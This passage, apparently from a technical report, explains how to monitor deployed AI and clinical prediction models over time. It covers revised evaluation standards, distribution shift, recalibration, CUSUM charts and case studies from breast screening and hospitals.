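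For a further 153 people, both the answers and the models fitted to them were inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues describe these people as making large updates to the importance of different factors. But their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it would grow even if every change were random. The study was also short, and its participants were members of the public answering questions about invented patients, so it can't show how professional judgements change over months or years.

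For the message model, the team can show reviewers the 16 anchors whose labels changed, with both labels, and ask them to explain the changes. They might say that a shelf collapsed at one site after several near misses that nobody had followed up. That explanation also applies to other messages, and if the reviewers stand by it after seeing their earlier labels, it is a good reason to change the definition. The head of safety can then write down the change and date it, so that an unwritten expectation becomes a rule others can examine.

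If reviewers can't explain the changes and disagree about which label is right, the team should treat the changes as noise and use the majority label from several reviewers. Reviewers can also have a consistent but bad reason for a change. For example, they might have stopped counting wet floors as hazards because each confirmed hazard means filling in a form. That shift would be real and lasting, but the remedy is to correct the reviewers or the form, not the definition. A lasting change is evidence that a standard has moved, but the decision to adopt the new standard should depend on the reasons for it.

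### How a revised rule affects older evaluations

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is an example of a written standard that changes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a revision, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also added guidance on context and oversight, changed some default behaviours and retired much of the detailed style guidance.

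Many edits to a rulebook have no effect on an evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", which shouldn't change whether any answer complies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges them broadly similar in philosophy and practice, but he lists several changes of substance. Their effect on an older test result depends on the kind of change:

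| Change to the rule | Example from October 2026 | What happens to an older result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The "red line" principles | It can still be compared with new results |
| Removed | The sections "love humanity" and "be curious" | It still describes the model, but no longer counts towards compliance |
| Different authority | Users can now override the rule on controlling side effects | Someone has to grade the saved answers again |
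| Added | A section on supporting human oversight | Tests written for the old text may not cover it |

According to the output of an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change to the side-effects rule made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Regrading the saved answers would show whether the change affects the test results.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite for the Spec, which uses 596 prompts to test 225 specific points in the text. An automated judge, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the model's answer and a short marking guide, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It repeats this five times, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

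Part of that rise comes from changes in the standard. Older models were trained under earlier versions of the Spec, so grading them against a more recent version puts them at a disadvantage. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge this, and OpenAI calls the effect small, but neither gives a figure. An evaluator could measure the effect by grading the same saved answers twice, once with the current Spec and marking guides and once with those that applied when each model was trained. The same version of the judge has to do both gradings. If GPT-4o scored 72% under the current Spec and guides and 78% under the earlier ones, six points of its shortfall would come from the change in the rules.

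Removing rules can also change a model's score. Suppose a model complied on 489 of the 596 prompts, or 82%. If 60 of the prompts tested style rules that no longer exist, and the model passed only 30 of those, then it complied on 459 of the remaining 536, or 86%. The model appears to have improved by about four points, although none of its answers changed. Guo and Wolfe expect the prompts to change along with the Spec, so a comparison between editions of the suite should use only the prompts whose rules stayed the same.

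A new model can also fail a new rule without having got worse. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and says training may lag behind it.

Scoring compliance separately from other qualities can limit how much of an evaluation goes out of date when a rule is revised. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes one score for whether an AI recommendation follows the applicable policy and another for whether evidence supports the reasons given. In a small trial, the two scores diverged in 51% of outputs. When a policy changes, only the policy score needs redoing, whereas a combined score would have to be replaced entirely. He also notes that a policy can itself be outdated, so high compliance may not lead to good outcomes.

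### Whether AI systems change the standards they are judged by

The standard for judging an AI system can change for reasons outside the system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that a system can also change the preferences and values that people later use to judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", after earlier research on predictions that influence the outcome they predict. For example, widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let such systems act on their own. People could then accept a system they would once have judged too independent, even though the system had not changed.

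Großmann argues for this but does not measure it, and the evidence for it is indirect. The Arena votes are consistent with one version of the argument, in which better models raised people's expectations of all models. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so Chen and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. They also found that voters were no harsher in their next verdict after seeing a strong model, so if exposure to better AI is the cause, it seems to work slowly.

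The votes also moved in the opposite direction to Großmann's example, because people became harder to please. AI systems could plausibly make people stricter about answer quality and more relaxed about how much a system does unsupervised, so evidence about one standard is weak evidence about the other.

In the message example, reviewers who mostly see messages the model has flagged may come to think of those as what a hazard looks like. Near misses, most of which the model doesn't flag, would then seem less and less like hazards. The measured catch rate would rise because the reviewers had stopped counting some of the hazards the model misses. To guard against this, some reviewers should label randomly chosen messages without seeing the model's scores, and the team should compare their labels with those of reviewers who work from the flags.

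If a system helped change the standard, judging it only by the new one lets it benefit from its own influence. This is a reason to ask for better justification before adopting the new standard, and to keep the old results for comparison. The new standard may still be right, since people can learn something from a system and endorse what they learned on reflection.

### The old standard, the new one, or both

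The old standard is the right one for checking whether the system has changed. Under the old definition, the model caught 90% of hazards in July, as it did in January, so there is nothing to repair. The old standard is also fairer for judging past decisions. Großmann compares this to negligence law, under which people are judged by what they could have known at the time, not by how things turned out. Whoever approved the model in January approved one with a 90% catch rate, not 67.5%, because near misses did not count then.

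But an organisation that kept to the old standard would go on reporting 90% while the model failed to flag most of the near misses the organisation now wants to find. The old standard also becomes harder to apply over time if it was never written down, because it survives only in old labels, which don't cover new kinds of message.

The new standard is the right one for deciding whether to keep using the model, but figures based on it can't be compared with earlier ones. A manager who sees only 90% in January and 67.5% in July will probably conclude that the model has failed. Revising a standard could also hide a real decline. If the team had narrowed the definition to exclude the kinds of hazard the model handles worst, the catch rate could have stayed at 90% while performance on the original 200 hazards fell.

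Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both a fixed-standard measure and a current one, and for most purposes this is the best choice. Suppose that in August the model really does get worse, and catches only 160 of the 200 hazards under the old definition, along with 36 of the 120 near misses:

| | January | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| New definition | Not measured | 67.5% | 61% |

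July's two figures show that the new definition accounts for the entire drop from 90% to 67.5%. August's figures show that the model has since got worse under both definitions. The same 20 additional misses lower the catch rate by ten points under the old definition but only about six under the new one, which counts more hazards. The team should therefore also set a new tolerance when it adopts a new definition. The old limit of 80% was ten points below January's figure. A limit ten points below 67.5% would be 57.5%, which is too low to have triggered an investigation in August.

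Reporting results under both the old and new definitions has two drawbacks. Reviewers have to keep applying a definition that the organisation has abandoned, and anyone with an interest in the result can quote whichever figure looks better. Selective quoting is easier to prevent if the team decides in advance which figure to use for each decision, for instance the old one for whether to investigate the model and the new one for whether to keep it in use. The team can stop labelling messages twice once it has several months of results under the new definition to use as the baseline. It can keep one month of messages with both sets of labels to link the new figures to the earlier ones.

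## Detecting a change in the environment

If the model, the judge and the definition of a hazard are the same as in January but the results differ, the messages have probably changed. In the earlier case, when hazards fall from 2% of messages to 1%, the catch rate stays at 90%, but the share of flags that are real falls from 27% to 15% (90 of 585). Reviewers now read 5.5 false alarms for every hazard flagged, up from 2.7, and may conclude that the model has got worse. Until somebody labels the messages, the only visible sign of the change is the fall in flags from 670 to 585.

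### Comparing new messages with old ones

Many monitors use only the messages or the model's outputs, because labels arrive late or never. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the methods medical researchers use for this.

A distance measure expresses the difference between two sets of data as a number. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work depends on how much of the distribution has to move and how far. A distance has no built-in threshold for raising an alarm, so the team has to learn how much it varies in ordinary months.

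A two-sample test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares values of a single number, such as the model's score, using the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. The chi-square test compares categories, such as the site a message came from.

The team can also train a classifier to tell January's messages from July's. If it can't do so on messages it wasn't trained on, there is no sign of a shift. Guan and colleagues cite a study of an AI system for diabetic eye disease in which such a classifier detected changes in image quality, patients' other illnesses and demographics. It did better than the statistical tests but needed more training data. A classifier will use any difference it can find, including dates and mentions of icy steps, so it makes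 sense to remove the dates and compare July with the previous July.

General tests are weak when the outcome is rare. Halving the number of hazards replaces only 1% of the messages, so the cumulative distribution of scores can't move by more than one percentage point anywhere. With 10,000 messages in each month, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of about 1.9 points to raise an alarm at the 5% level, so it would usually miss the change. Comparing the number of flags works better here. If nothing has changed and the messages are independent, a difference as large as the one between 670 and 585 flags has only about a 1% chance of arising.

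### Correcting the scores when hazards become rarer

The number of flags also gives an estimate of how common hazards are now. If the model still flags 90% of hazards and 5% of other messages, and π′ is the new frequency of hazards, then the flagged share of all messages is 0.90π′ + 0.05(1 − π′). Setting this equal to 0.0585 gives:

π′ = (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

The estimate is rough because chance affects both months' counts. The true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.7%, so several months of data would give a better estimate.

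With the new frequency, the team can correct the scores without retraining the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message reports a real hazard are:

odds = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [P(message | hazard) ÷ P(message | no hazard)]

Here π is the old frequency. If only the frequency has changed, the second bracket stays the same, so the team can multiply the old odds by the ratio of the new first bracket to the old one:

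(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.495

Multiplying the odds by 0.495 lowers a score of 0.20 to 0.11, which agrees with the earlier rough estimate, and a score of 0.90 to 0.82. The ranking of the messages by score stays the same.

If the organisation chose its threshold because a one-in-five chance of a hazard justifies a person's time, it should now flag only messages with an original score of at least 0.34, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.20. That would reduce false alarms but also lower the catch rate. If it chose the threshold to catch 90% of hazards, it should leave it unchanged.

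The correction holds only if January's scores were well calibrated and P(X|Y) hasn't changed, meaning that hazards and harmless messages each still read as they did. The number of flags can't confirm this. Suppose hazards are still 2% of messages, but a new reporting form has made harmless messages clearer, so the model flags only 4.1% of them. It then flags 180 hazards and 405 harmless messages, which is again 585. The share of flags that are real has risen to 31%, and applying the correction would make good scores worse. Reading the flagged messages would show which explanation is right, since about 90 should be real hazards if the correction holds and 180 if the new form is responsible.

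### Harmless alarms and silent failures

An alarm triggered by a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the model is making more errors. Suppose messages about vehicles rise from 5% to 25% of the total. If the model gets 5% of messages wrong on every subject, its error rate won't change. If it gets 15% of vehicle messages and 5% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate will rise by two percentage points. The incoming messages are the same in both cases, so comparing inputs can't distinguish them.

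Monitors often raise alarms about harmless shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* compares a new monitor, CALD, with 15 existing ones on 14 datasets. On one income-prediction dataset, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing monitors raised an alarm every time. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on a labelled anchor set. If the new data resemble the old, these aims conflict and the errors on the anchor set stay high. CALD raises an alarm if those errors fall unusually low.

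CALD raised no alarm on the income data. With the better of two models for each dataset, it detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. It also raised an alarm almost every time on two harmless shifts, in bank marketing and hospital readmissions. These results somewhat overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers chose one setting for each dataset using examples of the shift that CALD was supposed to detect. The researchers also prove that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly, for the same reason as in the vehicle example.

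*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its monitor detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. A team would need some labels to check the assumptions about them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes other recent methods, including one that trains a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors, and criticizes them all for not connecting an alarm to a decision about what to do next.

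The opposite failure, a concept shift that leaves the messages looking the same, is worse. Suppose the organisation switches to a lift contractor that does poor maintenance. People still report that the lift is making a noise, in the same words and about as often, but the noise now indicates a real fault more often. Detecting this requires labels or some other information about outcomes.

When a monitor finds a shift in the inputs, the team can sometimes measure its effect by reproducing it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose applying the observed change to older, labelled data. They distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs, because either can produce the same shift. For example, messages might be shorter because people are writing less, or because a mail server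 now cuts them off after 200 characters. In the second case, the team could cut January's messages at the same point and score them again. If the model then caught 150 of the 200 hazards instead of 180, repairing the server would let it catch 30 more each month. Leest and colleagues tested their method on real datasets, but with simulated faults.

### The UK medical regulator's working group

A shift also has to be named and ranked before anyone can decide how urgently to act. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency convened an expert group to discuss this for medical AI, and Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report its consensus. They divide drift into three types:

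| Type | What changes | Examples of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs | A different population, new measuring equipment |
| Target drift | The frequency of the outcome | A disease becomes more common, hospitals apply a label differently |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and outcomes | New diagnostic criteria, inconsistent labelling, a new decision threshold |

These definitions don't require everything else to stay the same, so finding target drift is not enough to justify the odds correction. The group counts a new decision threshold as concept drift, which is debatable because changing the threshold changes what the system does, not how inputs relate to outcomes.

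Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the population or the measurements have changed, and finally whether the labelling has changed. They present these checks as a way to find likely causes, not to prove them. For a served model, checking the version should come before these steps.

Under the framework, assessors judge the risk of a drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A gradual drift might take five to ten years and an abrupt one days or weeks. An unexpected improvement also deserves scrutiny. Size has no universal unit, but one useful measure is the number of patients whose treatment would change. Impact covers harm to patients, legal duties, data protection, fairness and the running of the service. By these criteria, the halving of hazards is large and possibly abrupt, but it mainly affects the reviewers' workload. The framework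 is based on expert consensus and has no rule for combining the four factors, so two assessors could rank the same drift differently.

### A software update that tripled recall rates

In one of the group's examples, an unchanged AI system for breast screening began recalling about three times as many women for further tests after an update to the software on the X-ray machines.

The evidence comes from 55,916 women who attended routine screening in north-east Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. The AI system read their images afterwards, so its results didn't affect anyone's care. At the threshold its developer had set in advance, it would have recalled almost half of the women, whereas the screening service recalled 5%. The researchers therefore set a threshold for the site, which revealed a sudden jump in the system's monthly recall rate on each of four machines, from between 8%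 and 13% with the old machine software to between 24% and 39% with the new.

There is strong evidence that the update caused the rise in recall rates, because the four machines were updated at different times and the rate for each rose when it was updated. The first human reader's recall rate stayed within roughly the same range, so a sudden change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the rise. Recall rates alone were enough to show the jump, but the developer needed cancer diagnoses to set new thresholds, and there were so few cancers after the update that it had to add 35 cases. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI system would have recalled 13% of women and detected 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

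*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in live use, from a later trial. The researchers ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites from November 2023, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. In the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Cancers that screening misses can take years to appear, so the researchers judged the system by its recall rate instead and raised the thresholds. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the second was still well above the target of no more than two percentage points above the human reader's rate.

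A weakness of this kind of proxy is that matching the system to the human readers would carry any change in their habits into the threshold, whether or not it was an improvement. Kelly and colleagues found that the readers had also changed since 2016 and were recalling fewer women without cancer. The whole trial included only 73 cancers found by screening, too few to show reliably whether the new thresholds missed more of them.

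### Two hospitals through the pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, one hospital shut down its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled, according to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024). The study examined models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition and hospital on older records and tested it on later ones, up to 2021.

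The models' ability to rank patients by risk did not change significantly between years in any of the six cases. Their probabilities, however, drifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the specialist centre, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suggest that labelling might explain the difference. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes, which depend on coding practice, while those for kidney injury came from an algorithm based largely on laboratory values.

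The share of patients with a sepsis alert stayed close to 13% at the specialist centre but rose every year at the community hospital, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. Sepsis was equally common there in both years (1.7%), so even if the model had caught every case, at most one alert in seven could have been correct in 2018 and one in ten in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to patient records that contained more observations each year, so a team that blamed Covid-19 would probably have missed the cause.

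The study found no significant change in clinical utility, which it measured by weighing correct alerts against false ones at the thresholds that matter to doctors. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that clinical utility stayed the same. The study also adjusted the data so that each condition's prevalence was the same every year, which removes one of the effects a hospital would experience.

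### Using late and partial labels

Labeling some recent cases is the surest way to find out whether a shift matters. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that clinicians often do this by hand and only sporadically, and argues for formal statistical tests instead.

When labels arrive late, the early ones may not be typical. An inspector can confirm a broken step in a day, but confirming a suspected gas leak might take weeks. If the team compares last month's messages with January's, it should use only the January labels that arrived within the same number of days as last month's labels have had to arrive. Otherwise, a difference in waiting time could look like a change in the hazards.

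A small number of true labels can also correct an estimate based on many automated labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most cases and people to label a few. Suppose the automated judge's labels imply that the message model is wrong about 6.0% of all messages, compared with 5.1% in January. On a random sample that people also label, the judge's labels imply an error rate of 5.5% and the human labels 7.0%. The judge's labels therefore understate the error rate by 1.5 points, and the corrected estimate for all messages is 7.5%. The method raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the original rate plus a tolerance.

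In one experiment, researchers made images gradually noisier and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. A monitor that combined the labelled and unlabelled data raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor with only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no true labels never did. When a language model answered questions that became harder, the delays were about 220 steps for the combined method and 250 with true labels alone. The gain is useful but modest. The standard setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

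The method also averages the error rate since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a recent failure after a long good record. If the message model missed 10% of hazards for a year and then began missing 30%, the average would take another year to reach the organisation's limit of 20%. Restarting the average every few months would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

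### When a correct warning looks false

Outcome labels can mislead if the system has changed the outcomes. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose alerts lead to early treatment. The treatment changes the patients' condition, the tests doctors order, and how both relate to the diagnosis.

The same could happen with the messages. Suppose the organisation stops relying on reviewers' labels and counts a hazard as real only if an inspector finds it a few days later. The model flags 180 of the 200 hazards as before, but staff repair 120 of those before the inspector arrives. The records now contain 80 hazards, 60 of which the model flagged. Its measured catch rate is 75% instead of 90%, and only 9% of its flags appear to be real. Both figures fall further if staff make repairs faster. If the team retrained the model on these records, it would learn that reports of loose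 railings usually don't indicate a hazard.

Medical risk scores have this problem when researchers refit them to current patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) uses the example of EuroSCORE2, a score for heart patients. A version refitted to current data would estimate the risk that remains after doctors have seen the existing score and possibly acted on it. A doctor could see a low estimate, conclude that the patient needs no treatment, and withdraw the care that had lowered the risk.

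The remedies all have costs:

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out set | A random group gets no warnings, and its outcomes show what happens without them | Members of the group lose the benefit of the warnings |
| Causal modelling | Analysts use records of interventions to estimate what would have happened otherwise | It needs detailed records and assumptions about why people acted |
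| Intervention testing | The team tests on a set number of cases whether predictions alter outcomes | It uses up cases, and the answer can go out of date |
| Recording before acting | Whoever responds to a warning notes what they found before fixing it | It works only if the problem is already visible |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that hold-out sets are difficult to use for models that predict hospital readmission or death. In the message example, withholding flags from 5% of messages would provide ten hazards a month, so the team would need almost nine months to collect the 86 required to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. During that time, about 77 hazards the model would have flagged would go without a warning, which is hard to justify.

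Causal modelling avoids this, but hospitals often can't supply the records it requires, particularly in the UK, where many lack the necessary digital systems. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that gives a yes-or-no answer, and suggests repeating it at intervals because predictions may begin to affect outcomes later. For the messages, the easiest solution is for repair staff to record that the railing was loose before they tighten it. A doctor who prevents sepsis can't make an equivalent record, because nobody can observe whether the patient would otherwise have developed it.

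### Agents whose tools and documents change

An agent's environment also includes the documents it retrieves and the tools it calls, so the environment can change while users' requests stay the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists updated tools and changes to medical record templates among the things that can alter a clinical system after release.

Suppose the message model reads a repair log before it scores each message. A contractor starts closing jobs in the log when they book the work instead of when they finish it. The log then lists broken stairs as repaired, and the model gives low scores to messages that report them. Neither the messages nor the model has changed. The team can run the model on the anchors twice, once with a saved copy of January's log and once with the current one. If the results differ by more than ordinary variation, the change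 in the log is the cause.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) argues that monitors should score every step of an agent's work because a fluent final answer can hide a bad document or a faulty tool. The method gives each step a risk between 0 and 1, then combines the risks into one number. For example, steps with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 have a combined risk of 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.35. The agent continues only if the combined risk is below a limit based on earlier runs with known results. Otherwise it searches again, declines to answer or passes the case to a person.

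In a simulation where documents and tools became less reliable, a method that checked only final answers let through failures in 10.4% of runs, above the target of 8%. The full method let through failures in only 0.6%, but it intervened in 68% of runs, compared with 57% for the answer-only method. In a small question-answering system built on public data, the full method reduced these failures from 12.2% to 1.0% with about the same number of interventions. Part of this advantage comes from counting any run with a failed step as a failure, even if the final answer was right.

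Most of the improvement came from scoring all the steps, and adapting to drift added little. The guarantee also weakens once the environment changes. In Opoku and Banahene's check, the estimated margin of error after the shift was 67.5 percentage points, although the observed failure rate was 0.3%. A margin that wide can't guarantee a failure rate of 8%, and they present it as a warning that the earlier runs no longer adequately support the guarantee. The team would then have to collect and label new runs with the current tools and documents.

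## Detecting outdated probabilities and recalibrating them

If the environment or the definition of a hazard changes, the message model's scores can go out of date even though the model works as before. A score of 0.20 might correspond to a hazard one time in five in January and nearly one time in three by autumn. The team can detect this by comparing scores with labels, and can often correct it by recalibrating. But recalibration can do harm if the team fits the new mapping to too few hazards, or if the scores are wrong because something has broken.

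### Measures of calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of hazards reviewers found divided by the number the scores predict, which is the sum of the scores. If January's 10,000 scores add up to 200 and reviewers found 200 hazards, the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high.

Two other measures use log-odds, written logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0, and 0.20 has a logit of −1.39. The analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the scores:

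logit(observed probability) = a + b × logit(score)

The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high scores are too high and low scores too low (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the scores are too high overall. If the analyst estimates a and b together, a no longer has this meaning, so analysts need to state which intercept they report.

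The calibration curve plots each score against the share of cases with that score that turned out to be real. It can reveal errors that the other measures miss, such as scores that are right at both ends but too high in the middle. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve, and consider it reasonable to calculate only the intercept and slope when there is less data. At 1,000 random messages a month, the organisation would need ten months to find 200 hazards.

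The ratio alone can be misleading, as these invented counts show:

| Average score | Messages | Hazards expected | Hazards found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 8% |
| 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 50 | 25% |
| Total | 1,200 | 130 | 130 | 11% |

The ratio is exactly 1, but the slope is about 0.53. The low scores are too low and the high scores are much too high, but these errors cancel out in the total.

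### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

In the table, messages with high scores are still more likely to report hazards than those with low scores, so a team that monitors only the ranking would see nothing wrong. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, or c-statistic, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen message that reports a hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen message that doesn't.

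*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports a test of a thyroid cancer model on patients from elsewhere. The model's AUC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 0.613. With that slope, a tenfold difference in predicted odds between two patients corresponds to only a twofold difference in their actual odds.

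Time can have a similar effect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.73. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%, a ratio of 0.37. A hospital with average results in the final year would have looked outstanding compared with the model's predictions.

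Wrong probabilities matter most when people act at a fixed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of cardiovascular risk tested on two million UK patients. The models' AUCs were almost the same (0.771 and 0.776), but the second model overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second 206.

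*Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical AI systems after release, found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. If a system's users rely on its probabilities, an unchanged AUC is therefore poor evidence that the system hasn't drifted.

### Adding up small deviations

Calibration often slips by a few per cent at a time, too little to notice in any one month. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954, adds up these small deviations until their total is large enough to justify an alarm.

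Take five later months in which the model's scores predict 200 hazards each month, and ordinary months vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 13. An automated judge that the team has already checked counts the hazards. Each month, the team converts the count to standard deviations above 200, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

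new sum = max(0, old sum + (observed − 200) ÷ 13 − 0.5)

| Month | Hazards observed | Standard deviations above 200 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 213 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 213 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 226 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 226 | 2 | 4.0 |

If the team sets the alarm threshold for the sum at 4, the alarm goes off in month five. A rule that requires a single month to be three standard deviations above 200 would need 239 hazards, so it doesn't raise an alarm in any of these months.

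Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, explain how to choose the two settings. The allowance is half the smallest shift the team wants to detect quickly, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, or 13 hazards. The threshold controls how often false alarms occur. (In their version, the sum has to exceed the threshold, so a chart that only reached 4.0 would need another month.)

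By a standard approximation, this chart takes about eight months on average to detect a lasting rise of 13 hazards a month, while the three-standard-deviation rule takes about 44. The chart gives a false alarm about once every 28 years, compared with once every 62 years for the simpler rule. It takes longer to detect a rise when fewer messages are labelled. With only 1,000 labelled messages a month, the team would expect 20 hazards, and the chart would take roughly 20 months to detect a 13% rise.

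A chart of totals would also miss the errors in the earlier table, where too many hazards at low scores balanced too few at high ones. Franck and colleagues designed a chart that compares each prediction with its outcome. The team first specifies an error worth detecting, for example that messages scoring 0.20 report hazards 31% of the time. The chart's running sum then rises by ln(0.31 ÷ 0.20), or 0.44, when such a message reports a hazard and falls by 0.15 when it doesn't. The alarm limit adjusts to the incoming scores so the chance of a false alarm stays constant.

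In simulations with limits meant to give a false alarm every 200 time points, false alarms came every 205 to 234 time points on average. When the researchers made the probabilities wrong, for instance by doubling or halving the true odds, the alarm came after 14 to 43 time points on average. They then trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any aeroplanes or birds. The chart gave no alarm over 8,000 familiar images, then gave one after 47 images of aeroplanes and birds. This test was close to the best possible case, because every image after the change was of an unfamiliar kind and its correct label was available at once.

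Partial changes take longer to detect. A monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) eventually detected one kind of weak, partial shift 96.2% of the time, but needed 1,919 observations on average. It also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so the team has to check whether calibration got better or worse before correcting anything.

### Calibration drift in US veterans' hospitals

Sharon Davis and her colleagues at Vanderbilt University have produced the longest series of studies on this problem, using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), they used different learning methods to build seven models from 2003 hospital admissions, then tested each model on admissions from the next nine years.

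All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with c-statistics around 0.75. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2% over the period, and the models overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew from year to year for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network.

Regression can also resist drift. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, ran the same comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission, and a type of regression that penalises large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. The studies linked the growing overestimates to the falling event rates. The differences between methods coincided with changes in how patients' characteristics related to kidney injury.

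If models drift at different rates, a fixed updating schedule will be too frequent for some and too slow for others. The group therefore developed a detector, which it published in 2020, to decide when to update. It works in four steps:

1. A calibration curve adjusts slightly after each new outcome, so that it reflects recent performance.
2. The detector compares each prediction with the curve to estimate how far off it is.
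3. An algorithm called Adwin (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly divides it into an older and a newer part. If the errors in the newer part are clearly larger, it raises an alarm.
4. Adwin discards the older part, and the team uses the rest to fit a correction.

A separate test is then used to choose the correction. Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* describes it as a way to choose between recalibration and refitting, with simple updates recommended unless a more complex one would perform better. Keeping the current model is also an option. When Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) applied the test to a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of regression, the models needed different amounts of updating at different times.

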